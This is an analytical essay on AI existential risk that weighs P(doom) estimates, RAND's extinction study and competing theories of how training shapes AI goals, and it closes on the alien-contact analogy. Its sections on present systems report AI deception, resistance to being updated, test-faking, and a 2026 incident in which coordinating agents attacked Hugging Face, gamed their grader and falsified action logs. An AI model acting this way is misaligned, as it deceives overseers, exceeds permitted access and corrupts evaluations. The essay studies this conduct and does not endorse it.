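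The method is most useful for finding where people disagree. The first two factors concern whether anyone will build extremely powerful AI, and the last two concern what will happen if somebody does, which is the subject of the conditional warning. In the example above, the chance of destruction given such AI is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Another of Cappelen and colleagues' examples has a P(doom) of about 48%, but a 72% chance of destruction given such AI. Experiments on how AI systems acquire their aims would provide evidence about the last two factors.

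Cappelen and colleagues also think their arithmetic makes it hard to put P(doom) below 5%. Someone who is 80% confident that a dead end or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI still leaves a 20% chance that it arrives. To keep P(doom) under 5%, this person must think there is more than a 75% chance that such an AI would have harmless goals or be reliably overseen, which Cappelen and colleagues consider a strong claim. But an optimist who thinks training works well may say 90%, and the arithmetic can't show that this is too high.

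The requirement to assume that the earlier stories have failed is easy to overlook, and it can change the answer a great deal. Suppose AI is equally likely to be manageable, so that each story has a 90% chance of coming true, or unmanageable, so that each has a 10% chance. Each story on its own then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances of failure gives a P(doom) of 6.25%. But the chance that all four fail is 0.01% if AI is manageable and 65.6% if it is unmanageable, so the correct figure is the average, about 33%. Once one story has failed, AI is probably unmanageable, so the others are likely to fail too.

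There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a reader could add a fifth story to cover them. If that story had a 50% chance of coming true once the other four had failed, it would halve every P(doom) in the table.

### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

Researchers have also studied stories of destruction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that studies national security, describes one such project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. RAND published the results in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

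The team examined whether and how an AI system could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. A disaster that left a few thousand people able to rebuild did not count. The team did not examine whether an AI would try.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion for each case. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They couldn't rule out extinction from pathogens, but couldn't determine whether it was a likely risk. They called climate manipulation a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. In all three cases, extinction was plausible only if somebody or something deliberately tried to cause it, and even then they would face major obstacles.

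Vermeer and his colleagues also concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

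The hypothesis suits this kind of search because one convincing scenario is enough to refute it. The result is also more persuasive because it partly contradicted what the team expected. But if the team had found no convincing scenario in any of the three cases, AI might still have been able to cause extinction in some other way.

The finding that an AI system must aim at extinction to cause it comes from three cases that all resemble deliberate attacks. In Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and in the third step of the argument for Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, an AI can kill people without wanting to, by taking or changing what they need to live. The team didn't examine that possibility, so their finding isn't evidence against it.

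Extinction is also only one kind of existential catastrophe. Critics of RAND's study point out that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that took permanent control but left most people alive would not count as a threat in the study, though many people would consider that outcome an existential catastrophe. The comparison is limited because the Dutch surrendered to an army already in their country, and an AI system would first need some comparable force.

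Even a flawless scenario would show only that AI *could* cause extinction. Similarly, the staff of every power station in a country could walk out at noon tomorrow and leave it without electricity. Nobody expects this, because we know a good deal about what the staff want and how their managers would respond. To support a prediction that AI *will* cause extinction, someone would have to show that an AI system is likely to have the relevant aims and abilities, and that people are unlikely to stop it. The RAND team deliberately left out the question of whether an AI system is likely to have those aims and abilities.

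### Why the details stay private

The aim of causing extinction could also come from a person. Nielsen (2024), a scientist who used to work on AI, argues in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that an obedient superintelligence could be extremely dangerous in the hands of a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that sought weapons to kill nearly everyone. Nielsen accepts that people who warn of such dangers should provide a detailed argument. When the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could be used and why they would explode.

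Nielsen thinks three "persuasion paradoxes" make this harder in the case of superintelligence. The one he stresses most is that if people can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Studies like RAND's can therefore cover only the dangers that humans are able to think of. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told colleagues, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's expertise didn't include the new physics.

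A superintelligence might find dangerous methods that people haven't thought of, so a list of known dangers shouldn't be treated as complete. But this possibility is a poor reason to expect catastrophe, because anyone can say that a superintelligence would think of something. Physicists who understood the atomic bomb could explain it to others, whereas nobody can explain a method that only a superintelligence could find.

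The second paradox is that a strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the catastrophe, as the programmers who fixed the Year 2000 problem say they did. The third is that describing a specific route to extinction is the most direct way to persuade people, but most people who could describe one are reluctant to work it out or share it because it might help someone carry it out. Nielsen considers this reluctance wise.

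The lack of a convincing public scenario is only weak evidence that none exists, because someone who could write one might not publish it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that somebody could write one, and a 20% chance that they would publish it if they could. Seeing nothing published should lower your estimate from 50% to about 44%. If they would almost certainly publish it, the lack of a published scenario would be strong evidence.

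Governments could ask experts with security clearance to examine such scenarios in private. The experts could publish their conclusions without the details, but everyone else would have to trust them. People who claim to have a convincing scenario that is too dangerous to share are asking for the same trust, and they should at least show it to a critic whom both sides accept.

### Finding the disputed premise

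People can assess much of the argument about AI without dangerous details. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what would cause what, and rarely about present facts.

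The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. LeCun thinks the risks are manageable, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

Across all the topics that Koçak and colleagues studied, 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The language models inferred these premises by assuming that each speaker's reasoning was coherent, so some of the inferred premises may be wrong. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

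Writing down an argument's premises makes it easier to see which ones people can test. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to protect their users from manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Researchers could build such an assistant and count how many manipulation attempts get through. Yampolskiy says that people get no second chance after an existential catastrophe, which is true by definition if the catastrophe kills everyone. But researchers can study whether AI systems fail in smaller ways first and whether people notice in time.

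## What can experiments on present AI systems show?

Experiments on present AI systems are cheaper and safer than building a superintelligence, but they can help us assess the conditional warning only if we also have a theory of how an AI system gets its aims. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training produces aims its makers did not intend. Barnett and colleagues hold that training produces roughly what it rewards: "You do get what you train for." An experiment can help us choose between these views only if the two theories lead us to expect different results.

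### Where the theories differ

In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, a page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine training an AI system to paint a barn red. The system might come to prefer red barns, but it might instead prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted. The difference would appear only in a new environment, such as one where the system could get approving looks without painting anything. In their comparison with evolution, the new environment has sperm and egg banks, where a donor could have hundreds of offspring but few people queue to donate.

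Under Barnett and colleagues' theory, AI systems can still behave badly, because companies can reward the wrong thing. If users give higher ratings to a chatbot that flatters them, and the company trains it on those ratings, both theories predict that the chatbot will flatter users, even if the company didn't intend it.

Neither side has published a list of predictions about present systems, but their arguments imply several.

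| Situation | If training yields unintended aims | If training yields roughly what it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, similar to training | good behaviour | good behaviour |
| Training accidentally rewards flattery or cheating | flattery or cheating | flattery or cheating |
| The system meets an unfamiliar situation | behaviour that people can't forecast from the rewards | behaviour that people can mostly forecast from the rewards |
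| Engineers cure a fault, then test the system in new ways | the fault often returns in another form | the cure mostly holds |
| Engineers apply the same cure to a more capable system | the cure fails more often | the cure works about as well |
| Investigators look for the cause of serious misbehaviour | often no reward explains it | a reward usually explains it |

Only the last four of the six rows can show which theory is right, and only once both sides replace words such as "often" and "mostly" with figures. For the third row, researchers could show outside forecasters how a company trained a model, ask them to predict how it will behave in fifty unfamiliar situations, and count the correct predictions.

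### Alien drives or human drives?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence from present systems is a list of six observations in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement:

1. An early version of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that could spread by itself.
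2. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models showed a willingness to kill a person rather than undergo an update, or at least acted it out.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard coding tasks by faking the tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
4. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
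5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

They think an "alien drives" theory predicts this. On that theory, AI systems have strange aims that coincide with helpfulness under ordinary conditions but diverge from it under unusual ones. They give most attention to the sixth observation. When asked whether to encourage a psychotic person's delusions, ChatGPT answers that this would be harmful, but it has encouraged such delusions in long conversations. A system can evidently have knowledge of good behaviour without acting on it.

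Barnett and colleagues read the same list as evidence of "human drives", since Hitler was human, as are blackmailers, flatterers and cheats. They add that these behaviours are rare in AI systems, as they are in people. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, so Barnett and colleagues argue that they should also accept superintelligent AI systems that are morally similar to humans.

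S.K. replies that Grok's behaviour was not very human. An xAI employee had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and almost no ordinary person would respond to such an instruction by playing Hitler. S.K. also mentions that ChatGPT and Claude models both showed an obsession with spirals, which people struggle to explain. S.K. thinks that even if AI systems have human drives, making them safe might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

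The dispute confuses whether an AI system's drives resemble ours with whether its makers intended them. A wish to avoid being shut down is human, but no company set out to create it in AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning depends only on a powerful system having unintended aims that it would pursue at our expense. The "human drives" reading is reassuring only if AI systems have also picked up human kindness and restraint, and would keep them after becoming much more powerful than any human has been.

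Yudkowsky and Soares give other examples of odd behaviour, which are evidence both for and against Barnett and colleagues' theory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled other players into a small box to protect them from threats, which few human players would do. But a chatbot that describes a holiday it took with its ex-wife is probably repeating the kind of thing people write, as the theory predicts.

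### Evidence that both sides expected

The six observations don't include how often each behavior occurs. Millions of people use these systems, so we would expect some alarming stories under any theory that allows occasional failures. Claude models appear most often in the laboratory examples, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say this is because only Anthropic sets up the relevant tests.

Even a reliable observation is weak evidence for one theory over another if it was about equally likely under both. Suppose the chance that some model would cheat on coding tests is 95% under the theory of unintended aims and 90% under the theory that training yields what it rewards, because a test that accepts faked answers rewards faking them. Someone who considered the two theories equally likely should then raise their probability for unintended aims from 50% to only 51% after learning that Claude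 3.7 Sonnet cheated.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their theory with a different rival view, that making AI systems nice is easy. If cheating had only a 20% chance under that view, the same news should raise the probability of their theory from 50% to 83%. The list is therefore good evidence against the view that good behaviour would take little effort, but very weak evidence against the view of Barnett and colleagues, who name flattery and cheating for rewards among the most plausible future risks from AI.

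To tell whether a model is copying humans or pursuing its own aims, researchers need cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. For example, they could train two small models on the same text, but remove every story of blackmail from the second model's copy. If models blackmail because they copy people, the second model should do it much less. If they blackmail because it is useful for many aims, a capable model might work it out without the stories.

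Researchers can also forbid the bad behaviour and see whether it stops. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, an optimistic essay, discusses an experiment in which a model that trades shares can profit from inside information. Real traders take legal risks too, so a model that used the information may have misjudged what its employers wanted. Misbehaviour fell to nearly 0% when the model's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. A model with a stubborn hidden aim of making money illegally should have responded less, so the result counts against such an aim in that model, at least in a short task where obeying meant giving up little.

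### Threats and bad habits

In an invented scenario from Anthropic, models chose to kill a person. This result should worry anyone who thought that present training had ruled out such choices. But it does little to show whether the models' drives are alien or human, since people also fight for their lives, and human fiction is full of machines that do the same. It is evidence about superintelligence only if we assume that a stronger system would do in reality what these models did in a story. If a model treated the scenario as fiction, its choice may reflect the conventions of fiction more than the model's own aims.

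Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had found the scheming in an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat those tests on the final version, but concluded from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other models in use. Extreme actions such as blackmail had become rare and hard to elicit, though they were still more common than in earlier models. Barnett and colleagues can see this as an ordinary repair. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present methods can train only "nice surface behavior," so on their view the repair may have changed the model's behaviour without changing its aims. This disagreement is about the fourth row of the table, and tests that nobody used during the repair would help to settle it.

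In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that made their own estimate slightly more optimistic. Betley and colleagues trained language models to write flawed code, and the models then also behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, such as declaring themselves Nazis. If training a model in one bad behaviour leads to others, training it in one good behaviour might lead to other good ones, and engineers could improve its behaviour in general by training it on a few kinds of task.

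They call this a minor update and give two reasons to doubt that it carries over to superintelligence. First, what the models have learned to treat as "good" may differ from what is actually good. Meta's Llama 2 model once refused, on ethical grounds, to explain how to gut a fish. A superintelligence that pursued such a distorted idea of goodness as hard as it could might do great harm. Second, a model can have an idea of goodness without being driven by it, as an actor can play a saint. The finding is reassuring about superintelligence only if we assume that the system's idea of goodness is accurate enough and will stay in control as the system becomes more capable.

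The finding also supports the theory of unintended aims in a way that their discussion leaves out. A model trained to write faulty code ends up praising Nazis, which one would hardly predict from the reward. Whether the result is good or bad news depends on whether researchers can learn to predict how far a habit will spread, which would let them use the effect as a tool.

### Curing known faults

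In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the clearest recent support for the view that training yields what it rewards. They tested whether AI systems could research ways to make other AI systems behave well. They chose ten known faults, including deception, flattery, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing training methods and trying them on a small model, in runs of about half an hour.

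Chen and colleagues measured each fault with three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. They averaged these scores so that a method that failed on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. They also kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the AI researchers, and tested the best methods in simulated conversations of several turns.

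The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The improvement also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large, which is the result that bears on the warning. On deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. This comparison concerns how fast safety research could go. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a fair one, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the AI's score was the best of about 150 attempts.

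The cures were less likely to hold if the theory of unintended aims is true, so these results somewhat lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. But when the AI researchers trained against a single benchmark, the cure did not carry over to other tests. This is evidence in the other direction, because we would expect it if there are many ways to do well in training. Using several different benchmarks prevented this problem for the ten faults, but nobody knows how many would be needed for a system that can tell which situations are tests.

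The results also depend on knowing the fault in advance. Each of the ten faults already had public benchmarks, and the small models, with roughly two to seven billion adjustable numbers, were probably too weak to plan around them. To extend the result to superintelligence, we have to assume that people will recognise the dangerous faults in time to measure them, and that a fix that still works after a fivefold increase in size will also work after a far larger increase in ability.

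The stronger model, which did the research in the experiment, sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4%, about 38, in which they detected cheating. In some runs the model resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, or built training data to imitate the benchmark. In others it concealed a step that broke the rules. The detected rate is low, but it leaves out any cheating that the monitoring missed.

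### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

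The agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI had told each of them to break into a program through one specified weakness, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of this effort went into cheating the test's automatic marking. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the marking worked. At least 20% of the agents in the records showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified small parts of it.

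The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Their instructions were clear, so this was not a misunderstanding of the kind the share-trading experiment suggests. The tasks were also longer than in that experiment and often impossible, and each agent could work with hundreds of others. In a separate study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so working in groups may partly explain the attack.

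Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected a few separate escapes and agents trying to get the answers. She was also surprised that agents sacrificed their own chances to help the group, and pressed each other to do so "in a very human way." She says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. One reader suggests a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task, and that hiding information and influencing the marker helped them do so.

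Anyone who expected agents to stop when they recognised that an action was wrong should raise their estimate of the risk after this incident. The incident does less to distinguish between the two theories about training. An agent that will do anything for a high score has an aim its makers did not intend, but training that rewards high scores could easily produce that aim. It is harder to explain in this way why agents sacrificed their own scores. But one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, which might account for the sacrifices.

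To decide between these explanations, investigators would have to examine the training itself, which this investigation did not cover. METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Evidence that OpenAI had rewarded agents for helping each other regardless of their instructions would support Barnett and colleagues' theory, while a thorough search that found no such reward would support Yudkowsky and Soares's.

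Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, and the researchers can't rule out that it misled them. The other 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The behaviour was also not quite universal. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points to one agent that judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

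Applying the incident to superintelligence assumes that the tendency to band together against instructions will persist in stronger systems despite developers' efforts to correct it. It also assumes that agents that break rules to pass a test would break them for ends that kill people. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which agents said they falsified records to deceive humans rather than the automatic marker, and they did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse.

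Gradualists can say they expected early failures like this, large enough to notice but small enough to survive. Cotra doubts the next failure will be as easy to see, because the agents made little effort to hide from people and could have tried harder. If she is right, a year without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety, and gradualists would lose some of the feedback they rely on.

### From weak systems to strong ones

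Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that lessons from present language models will apply to superintelligence. AI systems might modify themselves or build successors, and a new kind of algorithm might replace today's models. This warning applies to alarming findings as much as reassuring ones, so someone who dismisses Chen and colleagues' cures because the models were too weak would also have to discount blackmail by a weak model.

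A calculation shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose Lena gives the conditional warning a probability of 50%. If present systems are a good guide to superintelligence, a reassuring result has a 20% chance if the warning is true and an 80% chance if it is false. An alarming result has an 80% chance if the warning is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If present systems are a poor guide, each result has a 50% chance whether or not the warning is true.

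| Chance that present systems are a good guide | Lena's estimate after a reassuring result | Lena's estimate after an alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 10% | 47% | 53% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% |

If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that present systems are a good guide, even a result that looks decisive changes her estimate by three percentage points. People who react very differently to the same experiment may therefore agree about the experiment but disagree about how likely present systems are to be a good guide.

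Evidence about the first column comes from checking whether findings on one generation of systems hold for the next. Comparing systems that differ fivefold in size is a start. Comparisons across larger gaps in ability would provide more evidence, especially if the stronger systems could act for days without supervision, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. Nobody could check in this way whether findings hold for a system able to defeat us.

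In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI systems with alien motives might still be reliable enough in situations unlike their training. Carlsmith, who wrote the essay shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares. But he calls it extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to turn down chances to gain power. In his view, evidence that a system has alien drives is not enough to show that it will betray us, so experiments should also measure how reliably it behaves when betrayal would further its aims.

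### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

To test their disagreement against evidence, opponents have to find an event to which they give different probabilities. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects more gradual progress, tried to do this in November 2021 and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI system would be able to win gold in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

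Christiano also wrote down beforehand what he would conclude if an AI won gold. His probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap in AI abilities from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit, meaning a likelihood ratio of 2. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. A bystander who had trusted them equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky after a gold medal, or to about 52% for Christiano without one.

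In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the same rules as the students, in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed the outcome, so Yudkowsky won their bet.

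The medal was limited evidence even of mathematical ability. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* warned that a gold could mean very different things depending on which problems came up. Afterwards, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond anything a system had managed. If the problems had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold.

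The bet tested how fast AI would improve, not whether it would kill us. Christiano said at the time that it didn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence. But a sudden leap in abilities would leave less time to learn from failures, so his planned update has some indirect relevance to the danger.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for a more revealing disagreement. Yudkowsky proposed several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or companies spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but they struggled to find terms under which he could lose before the catastrophe. They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction, but found no clear disagreement that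 events would settle in time. After the medals, one reader admitted losing track of which views of the future the bet was supposed to test.

A bet about the causes of misbehaviour would test the warning more directly. After the next serious incident, independent investigators could try to trace the agents' behaviour to something their training rewarded. A believer in unintended aims might give the investigators a 30% chance of succeeding, and a believer in Barnett and colleagues' theory 80%. Success would favour the second theory by a ratio of about 2.7, and failure would favour the first by 3.5. Either result would be stronger evidence than the Olympiad medal, and it would concern the aims of AI systems. But nobody could settle the bet unless AI companies let outsiders examine their training records.

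## Is meeting an alien civilisation a useful comparison?

Nobody has a superintelligence to experiment on, so people sometimes compare its arrival to another unprecedented event, meeting a more advanced alien civilisation. The two subjects have been linked since at least 1971, when scientists at the first US–Soviet conference on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) spent an afternoon discussing how AI might revolutionise or destroy our world (Charbonneau, 2024, *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection*).

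### The message and the starship

The best-known version of the comparison comes from a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They imagined a superior alien civilisation sending us the message "We'll arrive in a few decades." They wrote that we would probably not just tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that the world was doing more or less this about AI. Russell told the story again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the version retold in TIME's article *Stuart Russell*, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

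Neither version describes the aliens as hostile. Hawking and his co-authors thought AI might be the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and either possibility is a reason to prepare. The story is a good answer to anyone who says we needn't worry about an event because nothing like it has happened before, since nobody who got such a message would wait for data on earlier alien landings before preparing.

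But the aliens' message is itself strong evidence that they exist, that they can cross space, and roughly when they will arrive. The comparison therefore takes for granted the arrival of superintelligence, which some people doubt. The complaint about the world's response is also dated. In 2014, the four authors saw little serious research on the danger outside a few nonprofit institutes. AI companies and governments now pay people to look for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, so critics can call the response inadequate, but they can no longer say that the danger is being ignored.

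In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander uses an alien starship to argue that not knowing what will happen doesn't make us safe. He imagines astronomers spotting a ship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. It might carry scientists, missionaries, or traders who want uranium for their reactor. The aliens might thrive at 800 degrees Fahrenheit and be on their way to Venus, or they might have died long ago. Few people would relax, however many harmless possibilities someone added to this list.

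The starship doesn't show that the danger is high, either. Alexander says he isn't sure what base rate to use for it, only that he wouldn't jump to zero. Much of the alarm comes from the ship's size, which suggests that its builders are far more powerful than we are. To make the same assumption about AI, we would have to assume that somebody has already built a superintelligence. The comparison is therefore relevant to the warning about what would happen if somebody built one, but it doesn't show whether anybody will.

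### Whether to call out

Scientists have argued for decades about a real decision of this kind, whether to send signals deliberately to possible civilisations elsewhere. This is called METI, or messaging extraterrestrial intelligence, while SETI involves only listening. The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev divided the field by sending messages from a large radar dish at Evpatoria in Crimea. According to Universe Today's *Who Speaks for Earth?*, smaller stations then sold transmissions as publicity stunts. They sent a Doritos commercial, an invitation in Klingon to an opera, and an entire science fiction film. These signals were probably too faint to detect with equipment like ours.

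Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth*, writes the value of sending a message as:

value of sending = P(aliens detect us) × average value of their response − cost

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the middle term is positive or negative.

Those who favour silence point out that humans have had radio for only about a century. Any civilisation we reach has probably had it for much longer, and would have more advanced technology. In Nautilus, John Gertz, a former chair of the SETI Institute's board, says that we know almost nothing about such beings, but that if they are hostile, "their abilities to do us harm can be absolute." A few enthusiasts with a transmitter would also be exposing everyone to this risk. But not every opponent is afraid. Frank Drake, who made the first modern radio search for aliens, mostly wanted the money spent on listening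 instead, according to Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI*.

The main argument for sending messages is that it is too late to hide. Our radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a hundred years, and astronomers on another planet might also detect our city lights or the gases in our atmosphere. Any hostile aliens could already have decided to harm us. Contact might also bring great benefits, such as advice on how to survive dangerous technology. Douglas Vakoch, a leading advocate of METI, adds that older civilisations may no longer use radio much, so younger ones like ours would have to start the conversation.

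The argument about leakage weakens the case for sending as well as the case for silence. Suppose aliens have a 10% chance of noticing us anyway, and a message raises it to 11%. The message then adds only one percentage point to the chance of contact, whether contact would be wonderful or terrible. Advocates of sending can reply that a deliberate message might bring an answer where leakage wouldn't, because it shows that we want to talk. Opponents agree that it might, but worry about who would answer.

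A writer in The New Atlantis finds both camps unsatisfying. Advocates of sending messages rely either on a dogmatic belief that aliens are kind or on vast distances to keep us safe. People will have only their imagination to go on until well after first contact. Even if a message reached a planet 50 light years away and someone there answered at once, the reply would arrive a century after the message was sent, when most of the people who had debated sending it would be dead.

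### A proof that nobody can know

Haqq-Misra thinks that only the discovery of aliens could settle whether contact would help or harm us, and he offers a mathematical proof. It uses the *halting problem*, the problem of finding a single method that can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Haqq-Misra imagines a program that stops only if it works out from the available information whether contact would be good or bad. Predicting whether this program will stop is an instance of the halting problem, so he concludes that the question about aliens is unanswerable too.

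To prove that the question about aliens is as hard as the halting problem, Haqq-Misra would have to show that a method for answering it could also solve the halting problem. His proof goes in the opposite direction, which doesn't establish that the question is hard. Turing showed that no method can determine whether a program will stop for *every* program, but the answer is easy for many individual programs, such as one that prints "hello" and then ends. Haqq-Misra's conclusion may still be right, simply because nobody has any data on aliens.

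Haqq-Misra argues that a ban on METI cannot be defended as a way to learn before acting, because no research short of a detection would settle whether METI is harmful. But research could change how probable harm seems. For example, a survey that found no artificial signals from the thousand nearest stars would lower the estimated chance of a quick response from any neighbours. SETI would also continue during a ban and might detect a civilisation, though it might never do so.

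Haqq-Misra says that without such evidence, each policy has to start from an assumption. Supporters of a ban assume that contact would do harm, while many advocates of METI assume that it would do good. He proposes "preliminary neutrality", which values the aliens' response at zero and so counts only the cost of sending a message. Under this policy, anyone willing to pay for a message may send one until somebody makes contact, and then all sending should stop for a worldwide discussion. But zero is also an assumption, because it treats a possible disaster and a possible triumph as cancelling out, which nobody has shown.

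Part of the dispute has therefore moved from what aliens would do to who should decide whether to send messages. Michael Michaud, a former American diplomat, says in Nautilus' *If ET Calls, Think Twice About Answering* that he wants a rational decision, ideally after an international discussion, and isn't trying to prevent communication. In the programme of the National Space Society's *METI International Special* (2017), the historian Steven Dick writes that both sides agree people should consult before anyone sends a message. They disagree about whether this should happen at the United Nations, in a smaller international body or among the researchers themselves. Vakoch, quoted by Centauri Dreams, thinks scientists can judge METI projects by peer review, as they judge other research. Reviewers could check whether a signal would reach its target, but they know no more than anyone else about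 who is there to receive it.

### Sorting the ways contact could go

In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) complain that most writers on the subject pick one outcome that suits their hopes or fears. Baum et al. collected as many possible outcomes as they could and sorted them by their effect on humanity. The table gives some of their examples.

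| Effect on humanity | How it might come about |
|---|---|
| Beneficial | We learn only that aliens exist; they share their science; we defeat an attack and study the technology left behind |
| Neutral | They hide from us, or we fail to notice them; their broadcasts turn out to be dull; they need our help and become a mild nuisance |
| Harmful on purpose | They eat, enslave or attack us; they destroy us to protect other civilisations |
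| Harmful by accident | They bring a disease or an invasive species; an AI system that has escaped their control reaches us; contact with a superior culture demoralises us |

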